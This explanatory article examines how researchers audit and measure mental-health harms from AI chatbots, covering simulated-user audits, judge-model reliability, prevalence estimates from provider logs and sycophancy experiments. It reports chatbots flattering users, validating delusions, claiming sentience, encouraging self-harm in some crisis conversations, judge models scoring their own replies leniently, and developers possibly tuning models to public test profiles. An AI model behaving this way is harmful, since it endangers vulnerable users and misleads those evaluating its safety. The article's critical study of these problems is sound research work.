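People with OCD have intrusive thoughts and find uncertainty very hard to tolerate. If a user with OCD asks whether touching a door handle could have made them ill, and the chatbot says they are completely safe, their anxiety fades for a while, which rewards them for asking. When the doubt returns, they ask again and get the same reassurance. They get no practice at living with doubt, so the checking and avoidance continue. Weilnhammer and colleagues call this a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, in which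 a reply that would help most people strengthens the process that keeps this user ill.

Under SIM-VAIL's rubric, a chatbot scores better if it acknowledges the user's distress, limits reassurance and encourages the user to tolerate some uncertainty or seek treatment.

This loop is hard to detect from single turns, because the eighth reassurance looks the same as the first when the judge scores only one message and one reply. The score for the whole conversation can account for the repetition, but the transcript still contains only part of the loop. A language model playing a user feels no relief and has no compulsion that could get stronger, so those steps come from clinical theory.

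The audit did not find this to be a major concern either. OCD had the lowest overall score of the five vulnerabilities, and seeking reassurance had the lowest of the six intentions. The chatbots may have handled these users well, or the judge may treat excessive reassurance as a minor fault.

In reports published with *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, reviewers raised two more objections. One reviewer pointed out that most people would also reassure a worried friend, and asked whether a chatbot should do better than an untrained human. The researchers answered that it should, because chatbots are available at all hours, reach huge numbers of people and can seem authoritative. Another reviewer argued that rising risk does not prove a loop, since a chatbot might escalate regardless of what the user says. In response, the researchers added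 an experiment in which replacing a single concerning reply made later replies safer.

### From one clinician to 27

The February version gave little evidence that the judge's scores were accurate. A second judge, GPT-5.2, gave similar scores (a correlation of 0.9). A psychiatrist on the research team reviewed 15% of the conversations. The researchers also told Grok 4 to write replies that deserved either a 1 or a 10 on each aspect of risk. For a typical aspect, the judge gave the worse reply the higher score about 98% of the time.

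These checks leave much uncertain. Two language models can make the same mistakes, and the psychiatrist had helped choose the 13 aspects. Extreme examples are easy to tell apart, especially when the model writing them uses the same descriptions as the judge.

One *Nature Medicine* reviewer said the conclusions were unpersuasive without human validation, and the editors asked for more experts. The researchers recruited 27 doctors online, 24 in Britain and three in the United States. The doctors rated 375 single turns for realism and safety without knowing the judge's score or which chatbot had replied. The researchers then replaced "clinically informed" with "clinically validated" throughout the paper.

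| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Judge and one doctor, single turns | Correlation of 0.49 |
| Two doctors, same single turns | Correlation of 0.41; intraclass correlation of 0.31 |
| Judge and the team's psychiatrist, whole conversations | Intraclass correlation of 0.73 |
| Same judge with reworded rubrics or instructions | Intraclass correlation of 0.96 |

The researchers call agreement between doctors the "human reliability ceiling" and stress that the judge exceeded it. But the real ceiling is higher. If two doctors' ratings correlate at 0.41, a judge that perfectly captured what the doctors have in common would correlate with a single doctor at about:

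√0.41 ≈ 0.64

The judge's scores would then contain no random error, whereas each doctor's rating does. The actual figure of 0.49 is about three-quarters of the maximum. The comparison with the doctors is also imprecise, because only 104 turns had ratings from two of them. With so few pairs, the true correlation between doctors could plausibly be between about 0.24 and 0.56.

The University of Oxford, where the senior author works, describes the agreement with clinicians as "substantial", but "moderate" would be fairer. The sample may even have inflated the agreement, because the researchers chose turns from across the judge's whole range of scores, and correlations tend to be higher when scores are more spread out.

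The low agreement between doctors is a bigger problem. Their intraclass correlation of 0.31 is below the usual minimum for acceptable agreement, and about the same as the best figure for the three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. The task probably contributed, because the doctors saw one turn without the rest of the conversation and rated it on a ten-point scale that defined only the two ends. None listed psychiatry as a specialty, although 16 of the 27 gave no specialty.

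The doctors also rated only overall safety, so their ratings do not validate the scores for dependence, flattery or any other specific harm. Each score needs its own check. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), another audit with simulated users, the judge agreed well with human raters on safety (0.72 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect) but much less on empathy (0.31 to 0.55).

### When a model judges itself

Judges may also be lenient towards their own replies. In SIM-VAIL, four of the tested chatbots also judged the conversations. On average, a model rated its own replies 0.9 points less concerning than the other three judges did. The gap was 1.76 points for Grok 4, 1.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.32 for GPT-5 and 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Grok 4 might be lenient towards all four models, but that can't easily explain the average gap, because equal leniency would raise Grok 4's own gap and lower the others'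 by the same total, leaving the average unchanged.

The researchers say that none of their main judges were among the nine tested chatbots. This is true of the judges that scored whole conversations, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored the individual turns in the doctors' study, was one of the nine. Its measured leniency towards itself was small, so the effect on the results is probably small.

### VERA-MH and suicide risk

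VERA-MH, from the mental health company Spring Health, covers only how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Its rubric asks whether the chatbot:

- notices possible risk
- asks about it directly
- guides the user to human help
- is supportive
- respects the limits of an AI

The judge answers a series of mostly yes-or-no questions, starting with the most serious failures, and its answers determine one of four ratings on each point. "Best practice" is the top rating, "suboptimal" is for flawed replies that are unlikely to hurt anyone, and "high potential for harm" is for dangerous ones. The fourth rating is for conversations in which the point doesn't apply, usually because the user showed no sign of risk.

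*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* tested an early version with ten user profiles and three chatbots: GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Six clinicians took part, and three of them rated each of the 90 conversations. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

| Comparison | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Between clinicians | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o as judge, with the clinicians' majority rating | 0.81 |
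| Three other judges, with the clinicians' majority rating | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| Between the four judges | 0.78 |
| Same judge, five runs | 0.92 to 0.98 |

The judge's 0.81 is not directly comparable with the clinicians' 0.77, because it measures agreement with a majority rating, which is less erratic than one person's. When the researchers treated the judge as one more rater alongside the clinicians, agreement was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone.

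The judges agreed well with the clinicians overall but still made some serious errors. The clinicians' majority found a high potential for harm in 106 ratings, and the four judges caught between 82 and 90 of them, missing 15% to 23%. Some failures were harder for the judge to spot than others. For example, the clinicians marked a chatbot down for diagnosing the user in 27 of 270 ratings, while GPT-4o, acting as judge, did so in 1 of 90. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". Under this rubric, a different answer to a single question can cause that split.

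The clinicians found that the chatbots almost always detected signs of risk but, in 144 of 270 ratings, failed to ask whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. A developer can act on this specific weakness more easily than on an overall score of 6 out of 10.

The simulated users were less convincing. On a five-point scale, clinicians gave them an average of 3.43 for how they presented their problems and 2.89 for how they communicated. Clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the profile 72% of the time, and most mismatches were ratings of lower risk than intended. Their ratings of how openly the user talked about suicidal thoughts matched only 37% of the time. The test may therefore include fewer users who only hint at suicidal thoughts than its designers planned, and such people are the hardest to detect.

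The six clinicians and the researchers all worked for Spring Health, and the clinicians received training and feedback during the study, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less. Belli and colleagues describe a newer version with 100 profiles, up to 30 turns per conversation and up to 35 questions for the judge. They cite the earlier agreement figures to support it, but Spring Health still needs to validate it.

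### Comparing the two audits

| | SIM-VAIL | VERA-MH |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 13 aspects of risk across five vulnerabilities | Response to suicide risk |
| Profiles | 30 | 10 in the validation study, 100 now |
| Simulated user's task | Steer towards a risky goal | Behave like a person with a given level of suicide risk |
| Longest conversation | 10 turns | 20 turns in the validation study, 30 now |
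| Scoring | 1 to 10 | Four categories, reached through specific questions |
| Judge's agreement with clinicians | Correlation of 0.49 with single doctors | Alpha of 0.81 with a majority of three clinicians |
| Clinicians | 27 outside doctors with an instruction sheet | Six trained clinicians from the company |
| Realism, out of 5 | 4.14 for single messages | 3.43 for presentation and 2.89 for communication in whole conversations |

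The agreement figures are different statistics, so the gap between 0.49 and 0.81 exaggerates the difference between the judges. Still, VERA-MH's specific questions probably help. Belli and colleagues report that the question-by-question format made both clinicians and judges more consistent.

The realism scores aren't directly comparable either. SIM-VAIL's doctors judged single messages by whether they could imagine a real person sending them. VERA-MH's clinicians read whole conversations and found the repetition least realistic, a problem that can't be seen in a single message.

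VERA-MH is better for checking how an English-language chatbot responds to suicidal adults. SIM-VAIL is more useful for finding unexpected weaknesses across different conditions. Clinicians should then read the transcripts to examine those weaknesses. Small differences between chatbots' SIM-VAIL scores are weak evidence that one is safer than another.

### Simulated conversations and ordinary use

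Neither audit can estimate how often chatbots harm people. The University of Oxford says explicitly that SIM-VAIL cannot, because its simulated users try to provoke bad replies. SIM-VAIL also gives each profile equal weight, although some kinds of user are surely much rarer than others. Its researchers call their results a "risk floor", since real users will bring problems that the audit missed. The term is reasonable if it means a minimum list of things that can go wrong, but harm could be more or less frequent in ordinary use than in the audit.

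Both audits send messages directly to the underlying model. A consumer app may add hidden instructions, memory of earlier chats or extra safety filters, any of which could change the replies.

The conversations are also short. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) argues that harmful spirals often involve hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. It describes an OpenAI test in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies about suicide and self-harm as conversations grew longer, while the October version declined less. A ten-turn test might have missed much of that difference.

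Asking clinicians whether a simulated user seems real is only a first check, because a message can be believable and still differ from what most patients write. *PSI-Bench* (2026), a test for simulated patients with depression, compares them with data from humans instead. Researchers could do the same for chatbot audits by checking whether simulated and real users with similar problems disclose as much, change the subject as often and respond similarly to a refusal.

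Developers can train their models to pass a published test. VERA-MH generates new conversations each time, so a model can't memorise them, but Belli and colleagues acknowledge that its user profiles are fixed and public. A company could tune its model to those profiles or report only its best run. An independent tester could keep some profiles secret. If a chatbot did much worse on the secret profiles than on equally difficult public ones, its public score would probably overstate how safe it is.

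### Connecting audit scores to harm

Even a perfect judge would measure only how a chatbot behaves. *Lost in Delusion* states that finding out whether a pattern of replies worsens psychosis would require following people over time in a prospective study with clinical oversight.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* proposes asking people, after a short chatbot conversation, how certain they are of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they feel and how much they want to keep chatting. Researchers could then ask about sleep and behaviour over the following days. Patients could also donate their transcripts and let researchers link them to health records, including hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. Transcripts alone are not enough, because some of the patients at highest risk say the least, and two people can write similar things in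 very different states of mind.

Researchers could then run the same judge on the donated transcripts and test whether high scores predict worse outcomes. But a simple correlation would be misleading. In SIM-VAIL, chatbots gave worse replies to simulated users with psychosis or mania, and real people with these conditions are more likely to end up in hospital whatever a chatbot tells them. High scores would therefore correlate with bad outcomes even if the replies did no harm, so researchers would have to compare people who were equally ill before the conversations began.

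## Measuring harm in real conversations

Only records of actual use can show how often people have dangerous conversations with chatbots. A large provider has far too many conversations to read, so it estimates the rate in four steps:

1. Experts write a taxonomy, which is a detailed guide to what counts as a sign of mania, for instance, and what a good or bad reply looks like.
2. Engineers build a classifier, a program that applies the taxonomy. It is often a language model with written instructions, much like the judges in audits.
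3. They run the classifier on a sample of conversations and count how many it flags.
4. People read some of those conversations to find out how often the classifier is wrong.

Human checking is the hardest step to scale. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that reviews ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. A company also has to decide to look for signs of harm to users. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators for a time searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or distress.

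### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common three kinds of conversation are:

| Area | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
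| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. The three groups overlap, so adding the rows would count some people twice. The share of users affected over a year would be higher than the weekly figure, because different people go through a crisis in different weeks.

These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Many of the people with psychosis or suicidal thoughts who use chatbots would have been just as ill without one. The attachment figure comes closest to measuring a harm, since OpenAI's taxonomy covers exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. But a classifier can only use what the user types, and someone who is neglecting a job or a marriage may never mention it.

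OpenAI also reports that its clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which the company calls "fair" reliability. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement, which depends on how many replies the clinicians considered undesirable. If they called half of the replies undesirable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they called only a fifth undesirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI's announcement does not include the split.

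More importantly, the clinicians were rating ChatGPT's replies. Their agreement is relevant to OpenAI's claim that a new model gives fewer bad replies, but it does not show that the classifier correctly identifies users who are psychotic or too attached. The announcement gives no error rates for that task. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change substantially as its taxonomies and methods develop, so a later rise or fall could come from a new definition.

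OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives no new prevalence figures, but it describes requests that can look harmless unless read alongside signs of distress in an earlier conversation. A classifier that looks at one message or one conversation would miss some of the users who make them. OpenAI now has a model write short "safety summaries" of such signs, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time.

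### Why rare problems are hard to count

Suppose that 0.15% of users really are emotionally dependent on a chatbot. A classifier catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). These error rates are invented, but they would be good for such a subtle judgment. Among a million users:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
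| Not dependent | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 11,335 flagged users, 1,350, or about 12%, are dependent. The classifier wrongly flags 1% of users who are not dependent, but that group is so large that the false positives outnumber the real cases. Treating the flagged share of all users as the prevalence would give 1.13%, more than seven times the true rate.

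The correction used for questionnaire surveys also works here:

true rate = (0.011335 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0015, or 0.15%

= (0.011335 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0015, or 0.15%

With a problem this rare, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. The next table shows what happens when researchers correct for 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity but the real values are slightly different:

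| Real sensitivity | Real specificity | Flagged per million | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 11,335 | 0.15% |
| 80% | 99% | 11,185 | 0.13% |
| 90% | 98.9% | 12,334 | 0.26% |
| 90% | 99.1% | 10,337 | 0.04% |

An error of ten percentage points in sensitivity barely changes the estimate, because it affects only the 1,500 dependent users. An error of 0.1 percentage points in specificity affects the other 998,500 users and can nearly double the estimate or cut it by almost three-quarters. Measuring a specificity of 99% to within 0.1 percentage points would require checking about 38,000 users who are not dependent.

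Checking a random sample of the flagged users takes less work. If reviewers read the conversations of 1,000 of them and find 119 real cases, then about 11.9% of the 11,335 flagged users, or 1,350, are dependent. Allowing for the 10% of cases that the classifier misses brings the estimate back to 0.15%, with a margin of error from about 0.12% to 0.18%.

The missed cases are harder to check. Only about one in 6,600 unflagged users is dependent, so reviewers who read a random sample would find almost none. They could concentrate on users who scored just below the threshold, but they would still miss people who show few of the signs in the taxonomy.

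OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off and compares it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI's classifier may be much better than the hypothetical one. If 0.15% is the share of users it flagged, its specificity must be at least about 99.85%, because it cannot have wrongly flagged more people than it flagged in total. But we still wouldn't know how many of the flagged users were real cases.

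Counting users instead of messages can make the problem worse. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in 10,000 and each user sends 50 messages a week. If the errors are independent, about 0.5% of users will get at least one false flag that week, over three times OpenAI's estimate for attachment. People who send more messages will also get more false flags, so heavy use will look riskier than it is. A provider can reduce these errors by requiring several flagged messages before it counts a user.

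### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied about 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, the consumer version of Anthropic's chatbot, over one week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that do not fit their own values. They looked for three kinds of distortion:

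| Kind | What happens | Severe example |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot could lead the user to a false picture of the world. | It confirms that the government is plotting against the user. |
| Value judgment distortion | The user hands moral judgments to the chatbot. | The user trusts no one else's ethical guidance. |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values. | The user lets the chatbot make decisions across many areas of life. |

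They also looked for four "amplifying factors" that might make distortion more likely: treating the chatbot as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it for daily life, and personal vulnerability, such as being in a crisis. Distortion generally became more common as these factors became more severe. The researchers do not count the factors themselves as harms, since deferring to an expert is often sensible.

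A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the study mostly measures the potential for distortion. For example, when someone asks Claude to write a break-up message, the transcript may not show whether the message is what they wanted or one they will regret sending.

The analysis first used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to remove conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intentions. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated every kind of distortion and every amplifying factor in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

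Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two types of distortion was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Severe vulnerability was much more common, at about one in 300. Moderate or severe distortion potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. The rate was under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. An average across all conversations is therefore a poor measure of the risk to someone who mainly asks for relationship advice.

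The screening step missed some cases, but probably too few to change the estimate much. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it removed about 12% of the conversations that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe. Correcting for a loss of that size would raise the estimate from 0.076% to only about 0.086%.

False alarms in the second stage are a bigger concern. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, only 1% of those that passed the screening. If Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly gave a severe rating to even 1% of the conversations that passed the screening, errors could account for nearly all of these cases.

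The validation was too small to rule this out. One person labelled 50 conversations on the seven scales, giving 350 ratings. The model matched the human rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is not very demanding on a four-level scale, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe ones. Even if the model had made no false "severe" ratings in 50 conversations, the true rate of such errors could plausibly be as high as 6%.

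Sharma and colleagues say that their results are not high-precision estimates. The comparisons between topics are more convincing than the absolute rates, since errors would have to differ greatly between topics to produce a gap between 8% and under 1%.

The researchers also searched for signs that distortion had actually happened. They found signs that a user had acted on a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user regretted a message Claude had written in 0.018%. Some users who had sent Claude's words to a partner or relative later wrote comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers think these rates are probably lower bounds, because users may not notice a distortion, or may regret something without telling the chatbot. That conclusion is reasonable only if the classifier used to detect these signs raised few false alarms, and the researchers had refined it on only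 a handful of real examples.

The study is strongest in describing how these conversations work. Reality distortion usually came from Claude agreeing too enthusiastically with what the user already believed, and seldom from Claude making things up. Users tended to ask for confirmation and build on it, and the distortion often grew during the conversation. When users asked about moral judgments and personal decisions, they more often returned with similar questions without the problem growing.

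The researchers also found the reassurance loops that SIM-VAIL tests for. Some users asked variations of the same question, on topics such as their health and relationships, over as many as 200 exchanges. Claude often pointed out the pattern, and many users agreed but kept asking. An audit that gave Claude credit for pointing out the pattern could miss that the user kept asking.

### Users liked many of the conversations

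Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's words and showed signs of regret.

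This makes user satisfaction a poor measure of harm, since someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy may be grateful for the help. But the ratings do not show that users prefer the distortion itself, because users rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply.

Distortion potential in the rated conversations also increased between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It increased within the riskiest topics too, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the trend. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. For example, if better models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users will leave ratings to complain about mistakes, and conversations about personal problems will make up a larger share of the rated conversations.

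We cannot use Anthropic's and OpenAI's rates to tell which chatbot is safer, because Anthropic counted conversations while OpenAI counted users and messages, and the two companies defined the problems differently.

### Logs that users donate

Researchers outside the companies can ask users to share their conversations. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI and offered them an extra $20 for their chat histories. The 237 who agreed supplied 464,687 messages.

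When people donate their chat logs, researchers can link the conversations to answers about the rest of each person's life, which they can't do by running classifiers on chat logs alone. Participants with a higher share of companionship conversations reported lower well-being. The donated logs also contained much more companionship than people's stated reasons for using the app suggested. Suicidal thoughts were among the topics in 18% of the conversations in which users disclosed sensitive things about themselves.

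The donors differ from other users. Only 21% of those surveyed took part, and they had to install a browser extension and download files, which favours people who are comfortable with computers. They also chose which conversations to donate, and might have left out the most embarrassing ones, which could be the most relevant to harm.

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this with a Heckman selection model. The model first uses the full survey to estimate who is likely to donate conversations, then adjusts the link between conversations and well-being for the difference between donors and everyone else. It depends on assumptions about why people donate that are hard to check, and it cannot recover the conversations that donors left out.

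Donated logs also cannot show whether companionship use lowers well-being or unhappy people look for company in a chatbot. Both explanations fit a survey that measures well-being only once.

### Logs from people with delusions

Other researchers begin with people who report harm. A single case can show the order of events. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the full ChatGPT history of a man named Brooks. Brooks had no history of mental illness but spent about three weeks in a paranoid spiral, which another chatbot, Google Gemini, helped him escape.

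Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, extended this approach to 19 people, whose logs contained 391,562 messages. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 features and used a language model to check every message for them. It labelled 37.5% of the chatbots' messages as attributing grand significance to the user or the conversation, and 21.2% as presenting the chatbot as sentient.

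The logs provide some evidence of possible mechanisms. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to present itself as sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Moore and colleagues caution that such messages could either cause the heavy use or result from it.

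The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, but encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often chatbots encouraged violent thoughts: a third of cases in its introduction and a chart, but 17% in the main text. The chart gives 16.7% as the rate for discouraging violence, so the main text may report that rate by mistake.

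The labelling shows why people need to check classifiers. On a test sample of 560 messages, the model agreed moderately with the researchers (a kappa of 0.57), nearly as well as they agreed with one another (0.61). But agreement was only 0.08 on whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, so the results for that feature mean little.

Two researchers also read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent, so an automatic count would have overstated violent messages by more than 60%. The share of false alarms would probably be higher in ordinary traffic, where such messages are much rarer than in these users' logs, which were full of disturbing material.

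The study has no comparison group. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so they cannot tell whether the chatbots flattered these 19 people more than they flatter other users. Applying the same labels to logs from equally heavy users without delusions would help to answer that. Moore told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals, and the evidence supports little more than that.

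### Reports of harm

Chat logs seldom include what happened afterwards. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots harmed them. About half came from the users themselves and most of the rest from relatives and partners.

Pairs of raters with clinical experience found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 reports. In 50 of those, the chatbot reportedly validated the beliefs. Of all the reports, 57% mentioned social isolation, 33% a relationship breakdown and 17% job loss. Four described a death by suicide.

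These reports show how severe the consequences can be, but the details are uncertain. Raters agreed only moderately on whether delusions were present (kappa = 0.52), because short accounts often don't reveal how firmly someone holds a belief. Nobody could verify a diagnosis. The share of reports mentioning isolation was 54 percentage points higher among reports from other people than among users' own. The form for relatives and partners asked directly about isolation, which may have raised the figure, but people who are losing touch with reality may also fail to notice their own isolation.

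The percentages describe people who chose to report harm, so they do not show how often chatbot users lose a job or a relationship. Morrin and colleagues call their work "preliminary signal detection", which is similar to collecting doctors' reports of suspected drug side effects. Those reports can prompt an investigation, but nobody can calculate the rate of side effects from them without also knowing how many people took the drug and how many cases went unreported.

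The dates are also hard to interpret. In most of the reports that included a date, the harm started between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI had extended ChatGPT's memory across conversations and released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. These changes may have contributed, but chatbot use was also growing, and the support group opened its form in August, when recent harms were the ones people were most likely to report.

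The reports and the 19 logs are not fully independent evidence, because Moore and colleagues also recruited through the Human Line Project and some people may appear in both studies.

Medical records can supply the missing diagnoses. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports on a study at one large medical centre where 61% of "AI psychosis" cases involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. Such patients may be especially vulnerable, but to establish that, researchers would need to compare the 61% with the share of first episodes among similar patients without chatbot-related delusions. Records will also miss patients whose doctors never asked about chatbots.

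| Source | What it can show | Main obstacle to estimating rates or causes |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's sample of conversations | Approximate rates of visible signs, and patterns across topics | Classifier errors; little information about users' lives |
| Donated logs with a survey | Links between kinds of use and well-being | Who donates, and which conversations they choose |
| Logs from people reporting harm | How conversations develop, and possible mechanisms | Very few people and no comparison group |
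| Collected reports | Kinds of harm and how severe they can be | Unverified accounts from people who chose to report |
| Medical records | Diagnoses and treatment | Doctors may not ask about chatbots; patients who never seek care are missing |

### Who can see the data

Companies have the best data for estimating rates of harm, but they are assessing their own products. A provider can draw a random sample of all its conversations, while outside researchers mostly see those that people choose to give them. The provider also decides what counts as a problem, how sensitive the classifier should be and whether to publish the result. Anthropic did publish an unflattering finding about its users' ratings, so the published results are not always reassuring. But unless the law gives them access, outsiders cannot check the figures or find out what a company chose not to measure.

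Privacy is a good reason not to share the logs. People tell chatbots about abuse, illness and crimes, often naming others who never agreed to take part. Deleting names may not hide someone's identity when the conversation describes their job, town and divorce. Moore and colleagues removed identifying details from their logs but still decided not to release them in full.

Privacy rules also limit what companies can learn. In the main part of Anthropic's study, software analysed the conversations and gave the researchers only summaries of grouped conversations. The researchers studied each conversation separately, so they could not see whether a user acted on advice and came back a week later. They checked the classifier on conversations that users had submitted with a rating, which may differ from ordinary ones. The study of trends also relied on rated conversations, because Anthropic keeps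 standard ones for only a limited time.

Several arrangements would expose less private material than releasing logs. Sharma and colleagues published their definitions and instructions, so another provider could run the same classifier on its own data. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised cases of harm, including borderline ones, with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. Outsiders could learn more about warning signs from these cases, but would still depend on the company's classifier to find them.

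Independent reviewers could instead work inside the company's systems and read a random sample of flagged conversations. The sample could be small, since 1,000 conversations were enough for a useful estimate in the example above. However, the reviewers would be reading the private messages of people who may be in serious distress. Asking for consent first would protect those people but bring back the selection problem of donated logs, because users who refuse may differ from those who agree.

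## Finding out whether the chatbot caused the change

People who use chatbots heavily for company tend to report lower well-being. The chatbot may be making them unhappy, or unhappy people may be turning to a chatbot. Something else, such as a divorce, may also lower someone's mood and leave them with more time alone to spend on a chatbot.

Random assignment can separate these explanations. If researchers toss a coin to decide who gets the chatbot, the two groups will start out alike on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. A later difference between them should come from the chatbot or from chance. Repeated measurement helps by showing whether the unhappiness came before or after the heavy use. But it can't by itself rule out the divorce as the cause, since the divorce may have come before both.

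To show that a chatbot caused a change, researchers need a comparison group as well as measurements before and after use. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave some American students the well-being app Flourish and tracked their loneliness during the autumn term. Loneliness fell among these students, but also among those without the app, probably because they were settling in. Without the comparison group, the researchers might have credited the app with the whole improvement.

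Random assignment can also show only the effects of what the researchers assigned. If they randomly assign which chatbot participants use but let participants choose how long to use it, any link between hours of use and well-being is still only a correlation.

### The comparison decides the answer

An experiment measures the effect of a chatbot relative to whatever the comparison group does. A prominent study of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) shows how much the choice of comparison group matters. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 models on requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. This is probably a difference in percentage points, because the human rate was zero by design in one set of prompts,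 so a relative increase can't be calculated. That set contained Reddit posts in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set the chatbot either to affirm the participant's actions or to disapprove of them. The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed people's ratings, relative to the critical one, on seven-point scales:

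| Outcome | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 and +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or repair the relationship | −1.45 and −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Half apologised or admitted fault after the sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after the critical one. Yet they rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to come back for advice. Telling them whether a reply came from a person or an AI did not change the reply's effect on their judgment.

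In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial*, Tappin accepts that the study is well designed to compare more and less sycophantic AI, but argues that it does not show whether using a sycophantic chatbot is harmful overall. In one experiment, the researchers instructed the comparison chatbot to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Without the sycophantic chatbot, few people would have taken their problem to such a harsh critic. Many would have talked to a partner or friend, who might have flattered them at least as much as the chatbot did. The human advice in the first part of the study came from Reddit users and advice columnists, who have less reason than a friend to be kind.

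The choice of comparison could even reverse the result. The percentages that Cheng and colleagues report imply that people in the live experiment rated themselves about 5.2 out of 7 for being in the right after the sycophantic chatbot and 4.2 after the critical one. The other two comparison figures below are invented:

| Comparison group | Its average rating | Apparent effect of the sycophantic chatbot |
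|---|---|---|
| Talked to the critical chatbot | 4.2 | +1.0 |
| Thought it over alone (invented) | 4.8 | +0.4 |
| Talked to a friend (invented) | 5.5 | −0.3 |

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, because people often took "neutral" replies as agreement. The published results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people more sure of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure.

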